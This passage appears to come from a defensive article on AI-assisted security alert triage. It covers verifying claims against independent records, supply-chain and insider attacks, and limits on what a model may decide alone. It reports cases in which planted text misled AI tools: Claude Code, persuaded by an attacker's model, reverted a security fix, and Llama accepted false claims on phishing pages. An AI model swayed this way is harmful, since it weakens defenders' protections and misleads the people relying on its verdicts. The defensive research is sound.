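The record of each run's outcome did contain a clue. Both runs that published malicious packages failed, because a test step caught a problem after the stolen token had already been used. SLSA says that an alert for packages published during failed runs would have detected the attack within minutes, but that the standard tools for checking attestations don't look at a run's outcome. An attacker who knew about such an alert could try to let the run finish normally. The alert still takes little effort, and it compares two records, the package's publication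 and the run's outcome, that would rarely conflict in an honest release.

An independent party could also rebuild the package from the same source on separate machines. Those machines wouldn't have the poisoned store, so the two results would differ. This works only if untampered builds produce identical files each time, and it can't detect malicious code in the source itself.

Several reports on the attack said the packages had attestations of SLSA's Build Level 3, which requires builds to be isolated from one another. But the build platform didn't meet that level, and according to SLSA, a platform that did would have blocked the poisoned store. So a defender may need to check a claimed security level too.

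### One alert: a backup at 02:10

In this invented example, a database server sends 40 gigabytes to an outside address at 02:10, and the sending program has the same name as the company's backup agent.

The program's name implies that it is the backup agent and that the transfer is a backup. To check the first claim, the tool fetches the program's signature, folder and parent process. The second claim matters more, because these could all match even in an attack if an intruder runs the company's genuine backup program and sends the data somewhere else. To check it, the tool fetches the backup schedule and the log of received data from the backup system, not from the database server, which the intruder may control.

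| What the tool finds | Mark | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A job for this server at 02:10 with the same destination, and about 40 gigabytes received | Confirmed | Counts as evidence that the transfer is harmless |
| A job at 23:00 to another destination, and nothing received at 02:10 | Contradicted | Severity rises |
| No answer from the backup system | Unconfirmed | The tool ignores the program's name |

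Odds show how much each piece of evidence should change the verdict. The rule is:

new odds of an attack = old odds × (share of attacks with this evidence ÷ share of harmless cases with it)

Suppose the size, hour and destination of the transfer put the odds of an attack at 9 to 1, a probability of 90%. Suppose also that backup names appear in 60% of such attacks and 70% of harmless cases. Seeing a backup name changes the odds to 9 × 0.60/0.70, or about 7.7 to 1, which is a probability of 88.5%. The name should hardly matter, because attackers use such names almost as often as harmless programs do.

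A matching record in the backup system turns up in 1% of attacks and 70% of harmless cases. Finding one lowers the odds of an attack from 9:1 to about 0.13:1 (9 × 0.01/0.70), which is a probability of about 11%.

Most of that drop depends on attackers being able to forge or borrow a matching record in only 1% of attacks. At 10%, the probability would be 56%. A team sees too few real attacks to estimate this share well from experience, so it has to consider who can write to the backup system and how well the company protects their accounts.

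Even at 11%, about one such transfer in nine is an attack, which may be too many to ignore when the data belongs to customers. A second matching record with the same rates would cut the probability to about 0.2%, but only if forging one record doesn't make it easier to forge the other. If one administrator's account can change both the schedule and the log, the second record adds very little.

A search that works but finds no match is also evidence of an attack. It would happen in 99% of attacks and 30% of harmless cases, so it raises the probability of an attack from 90% to about 97%. When the register is fairly complete, a tool that gives no weight to a claim without a record therefore slightly underestimates that probability. If the backup system is down, the tool is equally likely to get no answer in both cases, so the probability stays at 90%.

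### Stolen accounts, insiders and bad records

A record is independent of an intruder only if the intruder can't write to it. An intruder who steals a backup administrator's account can add a job to the schedule, and one who steals a security manager's account can approve a fake test. Requiring a second person to approve each entry makes both harder. The tool can also compare the time of the entry with the time of the activity, because a backup job added at 02:05 is weak evidence that a transfer at 02:10 is legitimate.

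A trusted insider can carry out an attack without stealing access. The maintainer who hid malicious code in the compression program XZ Utils used the right account and had permission to publish releases. A tool that checked either fact would have correctly confirmed it.

The false claim in that case was about what the changes did. Part of the malicious build instructions appeared in the published release files but not in the project's public repository, so comparing the two could have raised suspicion. The comparison might not have been conclusive, because release files often contain generated material that the repository lacks. A developer eventually discovered the code by investigating why remote logins had become slow. A tool should therefore treat a confirmed identity as evidence only about identity, and examine the code as closely as it would a stranger's.

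When records are incomplete, the tool can make the opposite mistake and flag harmless activity. In the backup example, 30% of harmless transfers had no matching record. If the tool sent all of them to an analyst, a company with 1,000 harmless backup alerts a month would have to review 300. Emergency repairs are especially likely to lack records because people fix the fault before filling in the form. Better registers would reduce this work, but someone has to maintain them.

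An attacker may also be able to poison a record without stealing an account. A record on the defender's system isn't independent if it repeats information the attacker supplied. For example, if an inventory takes the names and roles of machines from the machines' own reports, an intruder's machine could report that it is a backup server, and the inventory would then list it as one. CodeRabbit made a similar mistake when it searched for a safeguard and found the name in the attacker's own comment.

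### Leave the comparison to ordinary code

A model can have the right record in front of it and still accept the false claim, as Llama apparently did on many pages in Koide and colleagues' phishing test. The pull request experiment in *When AI Agrees Too Much* also suggests this. Claude Code checked changes against other evidence, and it rejected one for breaking the project's written security policy. But in the shakapacker project, the repository's history contained the original fix, with a message that began "CRITICAL SECURITY FIX". The attacker's model argued that this fix had broken something and that undoing it was a repair, and Claude Code accepted the argument after four revisions.

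Ordinary code isn't open to persuasion of this kind. It can make every comparison that has a definite answer:

- whether an address belongs to a crawler's published range
- whether a signature is valid and belongs to the named author
- whether a test or backup covers this machine at this time
- whether a scan finished, and on which version of the code
- whether a change removes lines that an earlier security fix added

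The last check would have flagged many of the reversed fixes in that experiment, though it would miss some where the surrounding code had changed. It would also flag some honest changes, so a match should lead to a closer review.

The model is more useful for finding claims in free text, which ordinary code does badly. It can then choose from a fixed list of lookups. An attacker can still influence that choice, as when a phishing page leads the filter to look up the wrong company. The software should run certain lookups for every alert of a given type, whatever the model extracts. For example, every large transfer could trigger a search of the backup system.

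The model should receive the result of the check as a short status, such as "backup record: contradicted", rather than the full text of the record, because a ticket or calendar entry can contain words that an attacker wrote in an email or web form. The model also shouldn't assign the status itself. Models often accept what their operator presents as a tool's result, so a mistaken "confirmed" could do more harm than the original claim.

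The experiments on planted text give only indirect evidence of how much this procedure would help. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test agents that can query other records. Koide and colleagues included a lookup, but only together with several other defences. Liu and Gao's separate checking step improved one model's detection, but it checked notes against the code under review, not against outside records. A direct test would run the same alerts with and without the lookup, and would include harmless alerts, out-of-date registers and some records that the attacker had forged.

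### What the model may decide alone

A false alarm usually takes an analyst a few minutes to check, while a wrongly closed alert can leave an intruder in the network for months. A tool can therefore give the model more freedom to raise alerts than to close them. Pandey and Bhujang recommend that a model advise inaction only when the supporting evidence is explicit and software can check it. For high-severity alerts, they would treat the model's output only as advice.

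Rules for alert triage could follow from this:

| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Raise the severity, or request more records | The model alone |
| Close a low-severity alert | The model, if ordinary code has checked the evidence for closing it |
| Close a high-severity alert | A person, with the model's advice |
| Handle a contradicted claim | A person |
| Handle a refusal, a malformed answer or a partly read file | A person |

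A team can't send every unconfirmed claim to an analyst because real attacks are so rare among alerts, and these rules don't require it to. If a web server receives an attack on a program it doesn't have, the tool can confirm from the inventory that the program is absent and close a low-severity alert, whatever the user agent contains. The tool can't use the user agent as its reason for closing the alert.

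Claim checking also doesn't fix the model's ordinary mistakes, such as those in Canale's run without an adaptive attacker. An analyst who reviews a random sample of closed alerts would help a team notice these mistakes. Because real attacks are so rare, the team should add some simulated ones to the sample.

Refusals and malformed answers should go to a person because they contain no verdict and the attacker's text may have caused them. The software should store them as "not judged" and keep the alert open at its original severity. With this rule, a person would have seen the few phishing pages on which GPT-5 still failed under Koide and colleagues' full defence.

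Running the model once more is reasonable after a network fault. After a refusal, though, each retry gives the model the same planted text, and a "benign" verdict on the third attempt may be due only to chance. If the tool does retry, it can count a "malicious" verdict but shouldn't close the alert on a "benign" one.

If an attacker floods the review queue with refusals, sorting the queue by the severity that the detection rule assigned helps, because a refusal doesn't change that severity. Ordinary code should also count refusals by source and raise a separate alert when one source's count rises suddenly.
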